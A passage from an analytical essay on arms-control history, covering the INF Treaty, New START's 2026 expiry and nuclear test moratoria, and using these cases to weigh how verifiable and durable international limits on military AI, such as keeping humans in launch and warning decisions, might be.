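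The withdrawals are good evidence that two rivals can make large cuts quickly without verification, but weaker evidence that they would do the same with weapons both still want. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, this was easy cooperation, because it required little that the two sides would not have done anyway. It was still valuable, because thousands of warheads left the field while the state that owned many of them was falling apart.

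### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, with inspectors from each side observing the other. Inspections lasted 13 years and ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled, because no banned missiles were supposed to remain.

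In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. According to American intelligence, the tests began around 2008 and worked like this:

1. Russia fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well above 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed this for missiles meant for ships or aircraft.
2. It then fired the same missile from a mobile land launcher, but to a range below 500 kilometres.
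3. Each flight looked legal by itself. Together, they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile that could fly further than the treaty allowed.

Russia denied this and said that the missile, the 9M729, could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed diplomats and journalists the missile's container. American officials stayed away and pointed out that looking at a parked missile doesn't show how far it can fly. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, mainly because American missile-defence launchers in Romania resembled ones that fire cruise missiles from ships.

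The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but neither side persuaded the other. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice, as the withdrawal clause required, and it left on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a land-based cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

Inspections had worked well in this case and the trouble came after they ended, so it does not favour unverified pledges. But it does not show that a binding treaty is enough either. Finding the missile through intelligence took years, and the United States could not publish everything it knew. It then had little to threaten Russia with, because the standard punishment is to end the agreement, which deters only a state that wants the agreement to last. Russian officials had complained since at least 2007 that the treaty barred Russia from building missiles that China and other neighbours were building.

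China also gave Washington a reason to leave the INF Treaty. China had never joined and had many missiles in the banned range, and Donald Trump mentioned it when he first announced his plan to withdraw. A two-sided limit on AI would also leave other countries unbound, which could give either party a reason to leave.

After the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended, Vladimir Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the kind it had banned in a region until American ones had arrived there. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed one such missile, the 9M729. In August 2025, the Russian foreign ministry declared that Russia no longer felt bound by the promise.

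### New START runs out

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Each side had accused the other of bad faith, but neither had formally withdrawn. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Inspectors visited bases on both sides. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports that the two governments also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over 15 years.

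Verification ended well before the limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation but said it would stay within the limits. For the treaty's last three years, the central limits rested on Russia's promise and American satellite observation.

New START permitted only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. Putin proposed that both countries voluntarily keep to the main limits for another year. Trump gave no formal reply, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, and Moscow concluded that neither side was bound. Trump then wrote that he would rather have a new and better treaty than extend one that was "being grossly violated". He also wanted the new treaty to include China.

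*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal under which the United States and Russia would avoid anything drastic for six months while they talked. Neither government confirmed it. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that the two countries were not in dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. The Shenzhen declaration of November also contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

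Experts quoted by Reuters thought each country could deploy hundreds of additional warheads within a couple of years. The delay gives both some time to see what the other is doing. It also makes the first year without a treaty weak evidence of whether restraint can survive without one.

Some cooperation did survive. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia still carry out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War. China rejects calls for new agreements to announce missile launches in advance, but it warned the United States before test launches into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. States give up little by taking these steps, and they risk having a test mistaken for an attack if they don't.

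The council also suggests that all three countries could one day promise to stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept this limit because it would probably not exceed it anyway. The pledge would therefore barely constrain China, but it could constrain the United States and Russia, which might want to go higher.

### Nuclear testing

States have promised several times to stop testing nuclear weapons. The first attempt began in late 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped without a treaty. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and set off about 50 explosions in two months, including the largest in history. It must have spent a good while preparing so many tests while the pause was still in effect. The United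 States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. It refused, and he resumed testing in February 1987, after holding back alone for a year and a half.

The present moratorium has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the five older nuclear powers used these tests as a reason to resume.

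The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to make the ban permanent. It has 188 signatures but has not entered into force because it still needs ratification by nine states, including the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Under international law, signatories are expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, which binds them more than a pledge would but less than a treaty in force.

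The treaty's network of sensors is already running, but the inspections it provides for cannot begin until it enters into force, as Daryl Kimball explained in Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The dispute of 2026 shows what this costs. American officials say that seismic data recorded in Kazakhstan on 22 June 2020 came from a nuclear explosion at the Chinese test site of Lop Nur. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reports the main claims and replies:

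- Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a large underground cavity had probably muffled the blast. He saw very little chance that it was anything but an explosion.
- China called the accusation "outright lies" and a pretext for American tests.
- The head of the test-ban organisation said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that its monitors can only observe explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT.
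- The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no conclusive evidence, and satellite pictures of the site showed no unusual activity.

The alleged explosion had a yield of only 10 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), so it would have been about a fiftieth of the size the organisation's head mentioned. Washington also accuses Russia of secret low-yield tests, which Moscow denies. Nobody has independently confirmed either charge.

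Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that he gave the order to the Pentagon, although the Department of Energy tests the weapons themselves, and that some people took him to mean missile tests. Yeaw said in February 2026 that the United States would match the Chinese and Russian standard, which ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere but not small ones underground. In March his superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that nobody had decided "how or what any testing program would look like", according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). By October the United States had still not tested a weapon.

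Both officials described the current situation as an intolerable disadvantage, but it is hard to see what the disadvantage is. The United States has conducted more than half of the 2,000-odd nuclear explosions in history. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if it resumed testing, other countries would follow and could catch up. On that argument, the United States should keep its moratorium even if China did cheat in 2020. Yeaw and DiNanno treat the moratorium as conditional, and they seem ready to act on evidence that outside specialists find inconclusive.

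Some governments have tried to make nuclear tests easier to detect. In May 2026, France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five older nuclear powers discuss ways to detect tests of any size. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to help recognise muffled explosions. CNN reported in October that Washington and Beijing had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, but Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that they had proposed any. Two days after the CNN report, the American mission to the UN held an event at which Yeaw argued that the test-ban treaty could not be verified. A government that wants to test has little reason to improve detection, so the American policies on detection and testing may come from people who disagree.

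### The cases compared

| Case | Was it binding? | Was it verified? | Who broke it? | What did the other side do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Nixon's decision was not; the 1972 convention was | No | The Soviet Union, secretly and on a large scale | The United States pressed Moscow but did not rearm |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | No | No | Russia in part, according to Washington | The United States complained, kept cutting for two decades, and ordered a new missile in 2023 |
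| INF Treaty | Yes | By inspectors until 2001, then only by intelligence | Russia, which denies it | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Nuclear test moratoria | No; the 1996 treaty is signed but not in force | By sensors, without inspections | The Soviet Union openly in 1961; Russia and China since, according to unconfirmed American claims | The United States resumed tests in 1961 and has threatened to since 2025 |

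The strongest evidence that restraint can last without verification is American conduct on biological weapons. The United States kept to its limit through years of suspicion that the Soviet Union was cheating, and continued to do so after the cheating was proven. The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 are weaker evidence, because both sides wanted to get rid of most of the weapons.

Soviet conduct on biological weapons is also the plainest failure. The Soviet Union, which expected to gain from cheating, signed an uninspected treaty and ignored it. Unverified restraint held only for the state that had its own reasons for it. The 1961 breakdown of the nuclear testing moratorium fits this pattern too, except that the Soviet Union broke it openly and the United States, which also wanted to test, quickly followed.

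Legal form made less difference than one might expect. The Soviet biological programme and the Russian missile, two of the clearest breaches, both violated binding treaties, while the moratorium on testing, which is not fully binding, has outlived the INF Treaty and New START. But governments used treaties for weapons they were afraid to give up alone, so the treaties covered the harder cases. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles in three years, which announcements alone probably would not have done.

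A rule that people, not AI, must make the launch decision looks most like the American position on biological weapons, because most states have little to gain from breaking it. A limit on using AI to track submarines would be closer to the INF Treaty, because it would take away something useful and would need inspections and a believable penalty. Limits on AI in warning and assessment resemble the dispute over small nuclear tests, because the threshold is hard to observe and a suspicious government can read an ambiguous event as a breach.

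### Where software differs

These limits all covered physical things, and breaking them or rebuilding what they had removed took time. The American army tested a missile 16 days after the INF Treaty ended but did not send a launcher for that kind of missile abroad until 2024. Even a simple underground nuclear test takes months to prepare. But a state that had kept a person in its warning system for 20 years could, in an afternoon, install software that bypassed that person, if the software was ready and nothing in the equipment prevented it.

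Software also leaves fewer traces. Of the four, the Soviet biological programme is the most similar to a secret AI programme, because it used ordinary laboratory equipment inside ordinary-looking buildings. Yet deaths downwind of its laboratory in Sverdlovsk still exposed it. An automated warning system might give no such sign until it raised a false alarm of an attack.

The missile and test ban disputes concerned clearly defined limits. Russia and the United States argued about whether a missile could fly more than 500 kilometres, which a flight test would have settled. The five older nuclear powers agree that the test ban covers any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association, so they dispute what happened, not what the ban means. There is no such agreement on what it means to keep a person in the loop, so a government accused of breaking a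 promise to do so could admit every fact and still deny the breach.

A state may also have to give up more over time to comply with a limit on AI, even if the wording stays the same. Giving up biological weapons seemed a small sacrifice in 1969, but within a few years genetic engineering raised the prospect of much more effective germs, and Soviet scientists used that prospect to win support for a larger programme. AI is improving faster than biology did in the 1970s. A state could accept a limit today because the software isn't good enough to be tempting, and find in ten years that the same limit requires a large sacrifice. American restraint on biological weapons survived such a change, but the United States had a nuclear arsenal that made these weapons unnecessary however effective they became.

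A broken limit on AI would be harder to restore than the moratorium on nuclear testing that ended in 1961. The nuclear powers could stop testing again simply by not setting off the next bomb, and several of them did. An early-warning centre that has handed its judgments to software will have let its analysts retire or move to other jobs. Its government could switch the software off immediately, but it would then need years to train replacements.
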